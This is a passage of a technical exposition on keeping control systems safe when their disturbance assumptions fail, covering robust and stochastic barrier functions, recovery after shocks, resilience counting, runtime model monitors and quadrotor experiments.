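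When a designer cannot guarantee safety with certainty, they can instead seek a guarantee that holds with some probability. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, give conditions for both kinds of guarantee and examine how safety changes if the noise is stronger or weaker than assumed.

### How much the tail matters

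Noise can have the expected variance but a different distribution. For example, the noise acting on the earlier controller that cancels all past deviation could follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, instead of a normal distribution with the same variance. The Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped, but the chance of a draw larger than y falls off only as 1/y³. The table shows the average number of steps before an exit. The last column gives the shortest average possible for any distribution with a mean of 0 and this variance.

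| Limit | Normal | Student-t | Worst for this variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | 370 | 72 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.7 million | 310 | 25 |
| 10 | 6.6 × 10²² | 2,400 | 100 |

With a limit of 5 and 100 steps a second, a designer who assumes normal noise expects an exit about every five hours. Under the Student-t distribution, exits occur about every three seconds. Raising the limit to 10 would practically eliminate exits if the noise were normal, but under the Student-t distribution it makes them only eight times rarer.

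Ordinary data do not distinguish the Student-t from the normal well. Draws larger than 2 are slightly rarer under the Student-t, so a designer who checks the noise at that size will see no sign of trouble. Draws larger than 5 are much more common under the Student-t, but a log of 100 Student-t draws has a 72% chance of containing none. The calculation with the 24th power of x also fails, because the average of that power is infinite under the Student-t.

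### Guarding against a whole set of distributions

Cosner and colleagues (2023) assume that the designer knows the distribution exactly, and they leave a version for a whole class of distributions to future work. The natural tool is an ambiguity set of possible distributions. In distributionally robust control, the controller chooses the action that does best against the least favourable member of the set. For barrier functions the requirement becomes:

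for every x in the safe set there is a permitted u such that, for every distribution in the ambiguity set, the average of h at the next step is at least αh(x).

This has the same order of quantifiers as robust control invariance, with distributions in place of disturbances. Ville's inequality then gives the same exit bound as before. The bound holds even if the true distribution changes at every step in response to the past, as long as it stays in the set, because the proof's only assumption about the noise is the inequality for the average.

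The simplest ambiguity set contains every distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of at most 1. In the example with a limit of 5, the average of h is then at least 24, so the bound of 1 − 0.96^K holds for every distribution in the set, including the normal and the Student-t. The bound is very loose for normal noise, but it cannot be improved for the set as a whole. Noise that is 0 with a chance of 96% and otherwise 5 or −5 with equal chances has a variance of exactly 1, and it reaches the limit in one step out of 25 on average. Slightly larger and rarer jumps would cross the limit with the same variance. A designer who knows only the variance therefore has to allow for an exit probability in each step about 70,000 times higher than for normal noise.

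Cosner and colleagues point out that their bound, which uses Freedman's inequality, holds for any distribution that respects the limits J and s², so the designer doesn't need to know the distribution's exact shape. But J bounds a single step, and such a bound may not exist for the disturbances considered here.

Another kind of set contains every distribution close to a reference model. One measure of closeness, total variation, is the largest amount by which two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. If the disagreement is at most 0.001 per step, the exit probability over K steps exceeds the model's by at most 0.001K, or ten percentage points after 100 steps. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that bounds based on one-step errors do not, in general, extend to unlimited time. For example, if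 an exit is impossible in the model but has a true probability of one in a million per step, the true exit probability is about 0.01% after 100 steps but approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

A set can also consist of all distributions within a permitted Wasserstein distance of the logged measurements. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If no logged disturbance exceeds 4, any probability beyond the limit of 5 must have moved by at least 1. If the permitted distance is 0.01, the chance of a disturbance beyond 5 is therefore at most 1%.

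All of these methods assume the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, and data can refute this but not confirm it, just as with W. Suppose the noise is standard normal except that one draw in a million has a size of 10,000. These rare draws add 100 to the variance, but a log of 1,000 draws has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them. The estimated variance would then be close to 1, and the bound based on it would be wrong.

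The designer also cannot just choose a very large set. If the permitted variance rises from 1 to 25, the set includes noise that equals 5 or −5 with equal probability, and the bound no longer gives any guarantee, even for a single step.

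## Guarantees that weaken in proportion to the disturbance

A proof of robust invariance covers only the disturbances in W. Some controllers have a guarantee that covers a wide range of disturbances, or even all of them, but weakens as the disturbances grow. In exchange, the designer has to accept that the state may cross the safety limit.

### One controller for many sizes of disturbance

Consider a system that loses half of any deviation at each step:

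x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k).

Suppose that no disturbance exceeds δ in size. The next state is then at most 0.5|x| + δ in size. If |x| is at most 2δ, the next state is also within 2δ. If |x| is more than 2δ, then δ is less than half of |x|, so the next state is smaller than the present one. At every step, therefore,

|x(k)| ≤ the larger of |x(0)| and 2δ.

The designer doesn't need to know δ to build this controller or to prove the formula. If x starts at 0, the same controller keeps it within 1 when disturbances are at most 0.5 and within 10 when they are at most 5.

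With a safety limit of 5, the formula guarantees safety only if δ is at most 2.5, so a designer who must keep x within the limit still needs a bound on w. But underestimating the bound does less harm here than in the running example, where a policy designed for disturbances of 0.5 lost control completely when they reached 0.7. If disturbances reach 2.75 instead of 2.5, x can reach at most 5.5.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define this property for systems in continuous time. As before, h is positive inside the intended set and negative outside. A controller makes the set input-to-state safe if there is an increasing function e, with e(0) = 0, that meets this condition:

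for every δ up to some maximum, and every disturbance no larger than δ, the state never leaves the set where h(x) ≥ −e(δ).

The controller and e are chosen before δ here, so a single controller must work for every disturbance size. In robust control invariance, W is fixed first, so the controller can depend on it.

Kolathaya and Ames wanted a way to calculate safety buffers. In earlier work, small sensing errors had made lane-keeping vehicles cross the edges of narrow lanes, and delays had made flying robots collide. Engineers usually added a buffer but had no theory for choosing its size. The function e gives the size of the buffer.

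Their example is the system ẋ = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2. With u = 0, x falls towards 0 from any positive value, so doing nothing is safe. But if a disturbance of 1 is added to u, the rate of change at x = 2 is −2 + 4 = 2, and x grows ever faster, becoming infinite after about 0.7 units of time.

Kolathaya and Ames replace u = 0 with u = −x². With a disturbance d, the rate of change of x becomes −x − x⁴ + x²d. The last two terms add up to at most d²/4, because d²/4 + x⁴ − x²d is the square of x² − d/2. The rate is therefore negative at x = 2 + d²/4, so x cannot pass that point. For d = 1 the new limit is 2.25. The formula is conservative, since x cannot cross 2 until d exceeds 4.5, and for d = 4.5 the formula gives a limit of 7.06.

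The same method works for other barrier functions. Suppose h rises at rate a per unit of correction, and the term Ka is added to the controller's output, with K > 0. This term raises h at a rate of Ka², while a disturbance of size d acting through the same actuators lowers it at a rate of at most |a|d, so the net loss rate is at most d²/(4K). If the original controller satisfied the barrier condition with constant γ, h never falls below −d²/(4Kγ). A larger K brings this bound closer to zero but requires stronger corrections.

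The method assumes that the disturbance acts where the actuators do, so it does not cover a gust that moves a variable the actuators do not directly affect. The definition also covers disturbances only up to a maximum δ. Kolathaya and Ames consider a version without a maximum less interesting, because large disturbances would push the state far into the unsafe region.

### Returning after a shock

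Disturbances are often mild for a long time and then briefly extreme. A shock is a disturbance outside W. After a shock, an ordinary safety filter may reject every available action. In the running example, if a shock has moved x to 4, the earlier filter for disturbances of up to 0.5 requires a correction of −1.8, but the strongest available is −1.2. No action passes the test, and the filter's rule doesn't specify what to do instead.

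Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, solve this for linear systems with a function that is also defined outside the set. They take h(x) to be 1 minus the factor by which the set has to be scaled for its edge to reach x. For the interval from −3 to 3, h is 1 − |x|/3, which is 0.5 at x = 1.5, zero at 3 and −0.1 at 3.3. The filter requires

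h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − s)h(x(k)), with s above 0 and at most 1.

Inside the set, this works like the barrier condition described earlier. Outside, where h is negative, the same inequality forces the overshoot to shrink. With s = 0.3, a state at 3.3 must move to 3.21 or less, then to 3.15 or less.

To ensure that some permitted action can meet this requirement, Wabersich and colleagues compute a larger set that is robust control invariant against an artificial disturbance, and certify only a scaled-down copy of it. With an artificial disturbance of 0.5, the larger set in the running example extends from −3.5 to 3.5. The controller can aim within 3 of the centre from anywhere in this set, since otherwise a disturbance of 0.5 could push the state out. The certified set therefore extends from −3 to 3, and the controller can bring the state back to it from the zone between 3 and 3.5.

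Widening the recovery zone shrinks the certified set. With an artificial disturbance of 0.2, the certified set extends to 4.8 and the recovery zone to 5. With 0.8, the certified set extends only to 1.2 and the recovery zone to 2.

The whole recovery zone lies within the safety limit, so the theorem guarantees that a state will return after leaving the certified set, but not after crossing the limit. The theorem also assumes that the shock is over, and a shock can carry the state past the recovery zone. From x = 3, a shock larger than 1.1 does this even with the strongest correction.

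Wabersich and colleagues simulated a chain of five inverted pendulums, with ten state variables. The state started outside the certified set and returned to it even though the filter received random commands. They also ran the filter on an electric motor, where it needed at most 28 microseconds of each 150-microsecond control cycle. The motor's state never left the certified set, so that experiment did not test recovery.

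*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) assumes no limit on the disturbances. Model predictive control plans a sequence of actions at each step, applies only the first, and then plans again. Each plan has to respect the safety limit and end in a small invariant set. After a shock, there may be no such plan. Engineers usually let the plan exceed the safety limit at a penalty, but the problem can still have no solution because the plan must end in the small set.

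Köhler and Zeilinger instead let the plan start from an imagined state from which a valid plan exists, and penalise the distance between that state and the measured one. The computer then applies the plan's first action to the real system. Suppose the state x shrinks by 20% a step when left alone, the limit is 5, and a shock has moved x to 9. A plan might start from 5. Because the same action affects both states equally, it cancels out of the difference between them, which falls from 4 to 3.2 and then to 2.56. The real state approaches the imagined one, which stays within the limit.

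For such systems they prove that every planning problem has a solution, that the state stays within a range that grows with the largest disturbance so far, and that it returns towards the target once the disturbances die out. They also limit the total violation. If v(k) is the distance by which x exceeds the limit at step k, then over any number of steps

sum of v² ≤ c₁ × (distance of the start from the plannable states)² + c₂/λ + c₃ × (sum of w²),

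where λ is the weight of the penalty and the constants do not depend on λ. If there are no disturbances and the start is plannable, only c₂/λ remains, and a heavy penalty makes it as small as the designer likes.

The guarantee that the state never crosses the limit is lost. Köhler and Zeilinger call the bound largely qualitative because its constants are hard to determine, and they recommend robust predictive control when no violation is acceptable. A designer can combine the two approaches by guaranteeing that the state stays within the limit for disturbances up to a chosen size, and keeping feasibility and stability for larger ones.

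One simulation starts a mass on a spring four times as far out as the edge of the region where the standard planner works. The new method and one of the three alternatives still found plans from there, while the other two had already failed at closer starting points. The successful alternative had a cost 16% higher than the new method's at the edge of the standard region, but 3% lower at the far point. At an intermediate starting point, two alternatives that directly minimise the violation exceeded the limits by 5–8% less than the new method did.

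### The point of no return

Köhler and Zeilinger's argument requires the system to be stable when left alone. The running example is unstable. Each step multiplies the gap between the real and imagined states by 1.2, so a gap of 4 grows to 4.8 and then 5.76. They note that with limited actuators and unlimited disturbances, robust stability is in general possible only for systems that are stable on their own. An unstable system would need more control than its actuators can supply.

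In the running example, the point of no return is 6. Once a shock is over, the full correction multiplies the distance below 6 by 1.2 at each step. From 5.5, x moves to 5.4, 5.28, 5.14 and 4.96, so the state is back within the safety limit after four steps. Recovery takes 13 steps from 5.9 and 26 steps from 5.99. At exactly 6, the state stays there. From 6.1, it moves to 6.12 and then 6.14, and no correction can bring it back.

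The actuators can therefore bring x back within the limit of 5 after a shock that leaves it between 5 and 6, but not after one that leaves it beyond 6. If the system shrank by 20% a step instead, the same actuators would bring x from 100 back within 5 in eleven steps.

Recovery from anywhere below 6 also requires that the disturbances stop. If disturbances of up to b continue, the controller can guarantee a return only from states below 6 − 5b. For example, a constant disturbance of 0.1 can hold x at 5.5 forever. With disturbances of up to 0.5, the limit falls to 3.5, the edge of the robust control invariant set.

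The cap on corrections also limits input-to-state safety. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the running example follows the halving formula at the start of this section as long as the corrections stay within the cap. If x starts at 0, the bound of 2δ holds for δ up to about 0.86. A steady disturbance of 0.9 raises x to 1.74 in five steps. At that point the correction the policy prescribes exceeds the cap of 1.2, and x grows without limit. A better policy can raise the limit on δ to 1, the critical size found earlier, but no higher.

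Even when the equations allow a return, crossing the limit may have changed the system. A currency can go back to its peg after a few days outside the permitted band, but a drone that has hit a wall no longer obeys the same transition relation. At Fukushima, the fuel melted even though the water receded.

### Counting shocks

A second shock may arrive before the system has recovered from the first. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water, which makes its movements imprecise. If W includes these slips, the proof has to allow for water everywhere all the time, and no controller can do the job. If W leaves them out, the robot may pass so close to a door frame that a single slip causes a collision. In the running example, no invariant set exists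 if W includes shocks of 2, although the controller could easily handle an occasional shock of that size.

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada proposed counting disturbances, without treating them as an opponent's moves or giving them probabilities. In their game, a controller and its environment move a token through a finite graph of states. Some states also have disturbance edges, which can override the controller's move and send the token elsewhere. The model assumes nothing about how often this happens. For such games, *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) defines the resilience of a state as the number of disturbances needed to defeat the best strategy from there. If the resilience is 4, the best strategy survives any three disturbances, whenever they occur, but four can defeat it.

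Suppose the running example has no ordinary disturbances, only shocks of up to 2, and x starts at 0. If every shock pushes the same way and the controller always applies the strongest useful correction, the first three shocks in a row take x to 2, 3.2 and 4.64. The fourth takes it to 6.37, past the limit and the point of no return. Steps without shocks only help the controller here, so the resilience of x = 0 is 4.

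One finds the resilience of every state by working backwards from the limit. States beyond 5 have resilience 0 because they are already past the limit. A single shock can push x past 5 from any state above 3.5, since 1.2 × 3.5 − 1.2 + 2 = 5, so states between 3.5 and 5 have resilience 1. States between 2.25 and 3.5 have resilience 2, and those between about 1.21 and 2.25 have resilience 3. From any state closer to 0, a single shock can push x to 2 or slightly more but never past 2.25, so they all have resilience 4.

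Neider and colleagues' general algorithm alternates two updates. The disturbance update gives a state resilience r + 1 if one of its disturbance edges leads to a state with resilience r. The risk update covers states that are dangerous even though they have no harmful disturbance edge of their own. For example, if one slip on a narrow bridge is fatal, the bridge has resilience 1. If oncoming traffic can force a robot from a crossing onto the bridge, the crossing also has resilience 1. The crossing has the same resilience if the robot could wait there forever but must use the bridge to do its job.

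The risk updates converge after at most two rounds per state. Each update requires solving ordinary games without disturbances, and the total number of these games grows in proportion to the number of states. Finding the best strategy is therefore only polynomially harder than solving the original game. For a large class of goals, including safety, the strategy depends only on the current state, so the controller doesn't need to know whether a disturbance has occurred.

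No finite number of disturbances can defeat the controller from the remaining states, but infinitely many might. Neider and colleagues give the example of a girl whose father keeps asking her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she sends her youngest brother, he may drop the jug, and a single accident is a disaster. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry with her, which she can accept any finite number of times but not infinitely often. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. To separate the last two cases, the algorithm solves a game in which the environment can use the disturbance edges at any time. The states from which the controller still wins can withstand infinitely many disturbances.

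For plain safety on a finite graph, this distinction disappears. A safety failure happens at a definite step, after finitely many disturbances, so a strategy that survives every finite number also survives infinitely many. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, 2019) extends this result to infinite graphs in which every state has finitely many possible successors. If a state can have infinitely many, there may be a different strategy for each number of disturbances and no single one that handles them all, as in the earlier game where a player names the start of a countdown. Even with finitely many successors, computing a strategy on an infinite graph can take a very long time. The paper's algorithm takes triply exponential time for programs with an unlimited call stack, where the disturbances might be exceptions.

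Samuel and colleagues apply the idea to continuous systems by dividing the states into cells and working out which cells can follow which. They compute these transitions twice, once with the normal disturbance set and once with a larger set that includes the spikes. Any transition that appears only with the larger set becomes a disturbance edge. The resulting controller is correct under normal disturbances and also avoids door frames where it can.

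Ordinary disturbances reduce resilience. If the running example also has ordinary disturbances of up to 0.5, the resilience of x = 0 falls from 4 to 3. The third shock leaves x at 4.64, inside the limit, but two ordinary disturbances then take it to 4.87 and then 5.14.

Resilience requires an assumption about the maximum size of shocks, but not about their number. The table gives the resilience of 0 for different maximum shock sizes, without ordinary disturbances.

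| Largest shock | Shocks needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
| 1.1 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| above 5 | 1 |

If the size has no limit, every state has resilience 1 at most.

The count also ignores timing. With two quiet steps after each shock of 2, x repeats the values 2, 1.2 and 0.24, and the controller can withstand the shocks forever. With only one quiet step, x passes the limit on the seventh shock. Resilience is 4 in both cases because it assumes the worst timing. Samuel and colleagues reply to those who would prefer probabilities that a realistic probability model is often hard to obtain, and that the best achievable probability of success doesn't show whether the system is certain to succeed when no spike occurs.

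### Weakening the requirement itself

Engineers who generate controllers automatically from a logical specification often write the specification as an implication: if the environment meets assumption A, the system must deliver guarantee G. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, point out that the implication is true whenever A is false. After a single violation of A, the controller can therefore do anything and still satisfy its specification.

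A logic by Tabuada and Neider grades how well a requirement holds. For "p is always true" it has five grades: p holds at every step, at all but finitely many steps, at infinitely many steps, at least once, or never. A specification with an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G from the system is fully satisfied only if G reaches at least the same grade as A. If the environment violates A at only finitely many steps, the system may also violate G at finitely many steps, but from some point on it has to meet G at every step.

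Whether any controller can meet such a specification still depends on the actuators. Let A be "w is always within 0.5" and G be "x is always within 3". In the running example, one shock that takes x beyond 6 breaks the bound in A once and the bound in G forever, so no controller can satisfy the graded version if such shocks are possible. If the dynamics instead shrink x by 20% a step, the controller can always bring x back within 3 after the last shock. But if a shock of 10 arrives every second step, always in the same direction, w is within 0.5 infinitely often, while x, once pushed out, never gets back within 3.

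Another weakness of a worst-case strategy is that it secures a certain grade but need not achieve a better one when the environment's moves allow it. Nayak and colleagues therefore construct adaptive strategies, which raise the target whenever the environment's moves make a better grade achievable. A stronger version also steers towards situations in which the environment has more chances to make a helpful move, but such a strategy does not always exist. Computing either kind takes time doubly exponential in the length of the specification, the same as ordinary synthesis from temporal logic.

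Their account of earlier work cites a survey by Bloem and colleagues that sorts approaches to robust synthesis into three groups. Some fulfil the guarantee as often as possible even when the assumption fails, some fulfil it whenever that is still possible, and some help the environment satisfy the assumption.

The grades are much coarser than a resilience count or an input-to-state bound. A controller gets the same grade whether there is one violation or a million, as long as the violations eventually stop, and whether it takes a second or a year to return to normal.

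## Detecting a broken assumption and falling back

A controller with a graded guarantee does not need to detect that a disturbance has left W, but detecting it lets the controller respond, for example by moving the state away from the limit while there is still room. An assumption monitor checks at run time whether observed behaviour still fits the model used in the proof.

In the running example, the computer checks the assumption after each step by subtracting the state predicted without a disturbance, 1.2x(k) + u(k), from the state it observes. The difference is the disturbance that occurred. Suppose that W runs from −0.5 to 0.5, x is 2 and the correction is −0.8, so the predicted state is 1.6. If the next reading is 1.9, the disturbance was 0.3, which the proof allows for. If the next reading is 2.7, the disturbance was 1.1, which is outside W, so the computer switches to a fallback controller,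 a simpler one that the designer trusts when the main controller is no longer reliable.

This is Smith and Doyle's invalidation test, run at every step instead of on a stored experiment. If the state was in the invariant set and the step passes the test, the new state is also in the set, but the next disturbance may still be of any size.

### Deriving the test from the proof

A designer can write the test for one equation by inspection, but in larger models it is easy to check the wrong thing. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows this with a water tank. A controller sets the flow f into the tank, between −1 and 1 litre per second, and acts again within ε seconds. The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The model lets the controller choose any flow up to (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

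A monitor that checks whether the level is between 0 and m raises an alarm only after the tank has overflowed. Checking the inductive invariant is no better, because here it is the same condition, and in general the proof guarantees nothing once the state is outside the invariant. Both checks can also miss a fault while the level is still within bounds, such as a valve filling a half-empty tank at twice the expected rate.

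Mitsch and Platzer check instead whether the model could have gone from the last observed state to the present one. They write this as a formula in the logic of the safety proof, stating that at least one run of the model connects the two states. The formula contains loops, free choices and differential equations, so a computer could not evaluate it in time. Their theorem prover, KeYmaera X, therefore transforms it beforehand into plain arithmetic. For the tank, with t as the time since the last decision, the result is

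−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_before)/ε,
x_after = x_before + f·t,
x_before ≥ 0, x_after ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

At run time the computer only has to substitute the measured values into the arithmetic. The arithmetic always implies the original formula, so the model allows any step that passes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars, says the observed state then "inherits the safety proof". A step that fails may occasionally be a false alarm, because the arithmetic can be stricter than the formula.

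Deriving the test by proof also prevents mistakes. For example, the model resets the clock to zero before the water flows, so a programmer might copy t = 0 into the monitor. The test would then fail whenever any time had passed.

The equation for x_after is too strict for a real tank, where the flow also depends on the pipes and the water level, so the monitor has to allow some slack. The running example shows how. The step is acceptable if

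there is a w between −0.5 and 0.5 such that x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w.

Eliminating w leaves |x(k+1) − 1.2x(k) − u(k)| ≤ 0.5, which is the subtraction described above.

This check on successive states is the model monitor. Mitsch and Platzer add a controller monitor, which works like a safety filter and replaces any action that the verified model does not permit. They also add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the next state would be safe even if the real system deviated from the model by a stated amount. If the allowed deviation is 0.8 in the running example, the controller has to aim within 2.7 of the centre, which it can do only if x is within 3.25. A single disturbance of 0.8 then leaves x within 3.5, and the proof applies again if later disturbances stay within 0.5. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from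 the model.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The handover usually follows the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The system switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* notes that formally verifying all the control software is often impractical. With Simplex, engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switching logic. The complex controller may issue commands that nobody can certify, provided that the simple one could still recover from the resulting state.

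The traditional rule switches to the fallback when the state nears the edge of the region that the fallback can handle. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second rule, triggered by a monitor of the uncertainty. In the running example, suppose x starts at 0 under the policy u = −0.4x, capped at 1.2, with a steady disturbance of 1.1. The state moves to 1.1, 1.98, 2.68, 3.25, 3.80 and 4.46, and passes the limit of 5 on the seventh step. The traditional rule, applied to the interval from −3.5 to 3.5, triggers on the fifth step, when the correction is already at its maximum. The monitor triggers on the first step, and a fallback that applies the full correction from then on delays the crossing to the thirteenth step.

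ModelPlex monitors can trigger the same switch. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), unlike Simplex monitors, they are derived from the verified model with a proof of correctness and check the whole model as well as the controls.

### Where the bound has to be right

Fisac and colleagues show that a wrong disturbance bound need not invalidate the proof everywhere, so falling back can still be useful. They treat the disturbance as an unknown function d(x) of the state, with a bound that can also vary with the state, and compute the safety value V from the worst-case game described earlier.

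For any level α of zero or more, the set of states where V is at least α is robustly invariant, because the optimal safe action can keep V from falling as long as the disturbance is within its bound. In continuous time, a path can leave the set only by crossing its edge, where V equals α, so the bound has to be right only there and can be wrong by any amount elsewhere. A state is safe if the bound is correct on any one of the edges between it and the limit.

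In the continuous version of the running example, V is 3 at x = 2 and x = −2. Suppose the real disturbance is at most 0.5 at those two states, as assumed, but pushes outwards with a strength of 3 near x = 1. The state moves outwards quickly from 1 and then slows down. At 2, growth adds 0.4 and the disturbance adds at most 0.5, while the full correction subtracts 1.2, so the state cannot pass. Even a disturbance of 100 beyond 2 would do no harm, because the state never gets there. The stepwise version lacks this protection, because a disturbance of 3 takes x from 1 to 3 in a single step, over the edge at 2.

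The theorem does not identify the correct edge, so Fisac and colleagues estimate the probability that one exists. Their Gaussian process gives d(x) a normal distribution at every state and correlates its values at nearby states, so a measurement at one state also narrows the estimates around it. For a single disturbance variable, the 95% bound is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The computer solves the game with these bounds and, as new measurements arrive, recalculates the probability that they are still right.

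Suppose the bound at some state is ±1 and new data give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that the disturbance is within the bound is then 84%. If the estimate rises to 1.1, the probability falls to 31%. When the probability is below a chosen threshold, the controller applies the optimal safe action, which raises V and so moves the state towards the inner level sets. The learning controller resumes once the probability recovers.

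Applying the theorem requires computing the probability that the bound holds along an entire edge. Fisac and colleagues report that numerical methods can efficiently handle only about 25 points at a time. They suggest checking each edge at that many points and using the most promising edge, but even this can be too slow for a robot's onboard computer. Their experiments therefore use a faster test that covers only the current state. It guarantees, with at least the stated probability, that the safe action keeps V from falling at that moment, but not that the system stays safe afterward.

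### Three quadrotor experiments

Tests of the method used small quadrotor helicopters in a room 2.8 m high. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured both. A learning algorithm controlled the aircraft to follow a prescribed altitude, and the safety controller could override it.

In the first experiment the learning algorithm began in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the vehicle fell. The safety controller, which assumed an unmodelled acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust near the floor and held the vehicle just above it. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed by itself, and by 60 seconds it roughly followed a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The vehicle never crashed. The monitor was switched off, so this flight tested only the robust safe set.

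The second flight, with the monitor on, began with the same bound of 1.5 m/s². After collecting ten seconds of data, the computer took about two seconds to calculate a new bound and safe set. This was too little data, so the new set was too large. The vehicle soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the monitor repeatedly made it climb instead of following the path towards the floor. A set based on 20 seconds of data was smaller, and the monitor no longer needed to intervene. The monitor had compensated for a poor estimate until a better one was ready.

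The third experiment used a lighter vehicle and a bound of 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a floor fan that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the vehicle descended. Without the monitor, the vehicle hit the ground several times, and again when its path next entered the airflow. With the monitor, it detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

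The fan also violated the theory's assumption that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, so the success is evidence that the lightweight test can work even when an assumption of its proof does not hold. This evidence is narrow because it compares one plotted flight with the monitor and one without, for a system with two state variables and a disturbance that grew gradually as the vehicle approached the floor.

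### How much time an alarm buys

In the fan experiment, the vehicle had a safe region to retreat to. Whether such a region exists depends on how far the true disturbance exceeds the assumed one. In the running example, suppose the designer assumed disturbances of up to 0.5 and the real ones reach 0.8. The interval from −2 to 2 is invariant against 0.8, so a controller that detects the larger disturbance while x is in that interval can keep the system safe forever with the same actuators. Starting from x = 3.5, a steady disturbance of 0.8 drives x over the limit on the fourth step, whatever the controller does.

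If the real disturbance is 1.1, it exceeds the critical size of 1, so no invariant set exists. From x = 3.5, even with the full correction at every step, a steady disturbance of 1.1 takes the state to 4.1, 4.82 and 5.68, so it crosses the limit on the third step. From x = 2, the state goes through 2.3, 2.66, 3.09, 3.61, 4.23 and 4.98, and crosses on the seventh step. The monitor raises the alarm after the first step in both cases. The table gives the lead time, which is the number of steps from the alarm to the crossing. The last column shows how much correction a second actuator would have to add to hold the state where it is when the alarm sounds.

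| x when the disturbance begins | x at the alarm | Steps left | Extra correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.1 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 12 | 0.12 |

Staying further inside the safe set leaves more time for a remedy and makes the remedy easier, but without one the state still crosses the limit. Suppose a backup actuator takes four steps to start and then adds 0.75. If the disturbance begins at x = 2, the state is at 4.23 when the backup starts, and the two actuators together can hold it there. If the disturbance begins at x = 3.5, the backup starts two steps too late.

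### Shocks and slow drift

A monitor checks a disturbance only after it has acted, so if a single shock pushes x past the limit, the alarm comes too late to prevent the failure. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that their model monitor may detect a deviation only after the system has become unsafe. Their prediction monitor addresses this by leaving a margin for unexpected disturbances, but only up to a stated size.

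Monitoring other assumptions can give earlier warning. At Fukushima, a monitor that compared each wave with the assumed maximum of 5.5 m would have raised an alarm only when the second wave was flooding the plant. But about 50 minutes before that wave arrived, the ground under some of the reactors had shaken harder than the designers had estimated. A monitor that also checked the earthquake assumptions would have raised an alarm then, though only an operator who connected the earthquake with the tsunami risk could have used it.

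A slow change can be harder to detect than a shock. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, consider an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed to within 0.1. Their model assumes the true speed is constant, so two successive readings can differ by at most 0.2. A monitor that compares only successive readings would indefinitely accept a speed that rises by 0.05 a step. They therefore keep the range of speeds that fit all the readings so far. If the readings are exact, this drift empties the range on the fifth step, when the total rise first exceeds 0.2.

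Their guarantee assumes working sensors, and a faulty one can hide a failure completely. Suppose the sensor in the running example reads 2 too low. The growth of the hidden 2 units looks like a steady disturbance of 0.4. If the real disturbances never exceed 0.1, every disturbance the monitor calculates lies within W. The safety filter would let a controller hold the reading at 3.4 with a correction of −1.08 while the true state is 5.4. Only information from outside the model, such as a second sensor of a different type, can reveal the error. Mitsch and Platzer also rely on combining several sensors to detect faults.

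Learned world models can lose a variable less obviously, when they compress their observations into a list of numbers. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that this list can omit a hazard and still be good enough for the robot's task. In its hypothetical example, a robot's internal state no longer includes an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path. A monitor that compares predicted lists with those computed from new observations would find no mismatch, because the obstacle is missing from both. The survey reports that the geometry is easier to inspect in models that represent objects and occupied space explicitly, but that these models can also miss rare or hidden objects.

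A robot may also detect a mismatch too late because it has never visited the place where its model is wrong. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery robot that learns in the main corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Delgrange proposes that a verifier should track where the model is reliable and mark the shortcut as uncertified before the robot enters. This would warn the robot before it has any observations from the shortcut to compare with its predictions. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the robot has explored everything. Seo and Bajcsy tested a step in this direction with a robot-arm filter that excluded states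 unlike its training data, though it did not prevent every failure.

### A fallback that shares the mistake

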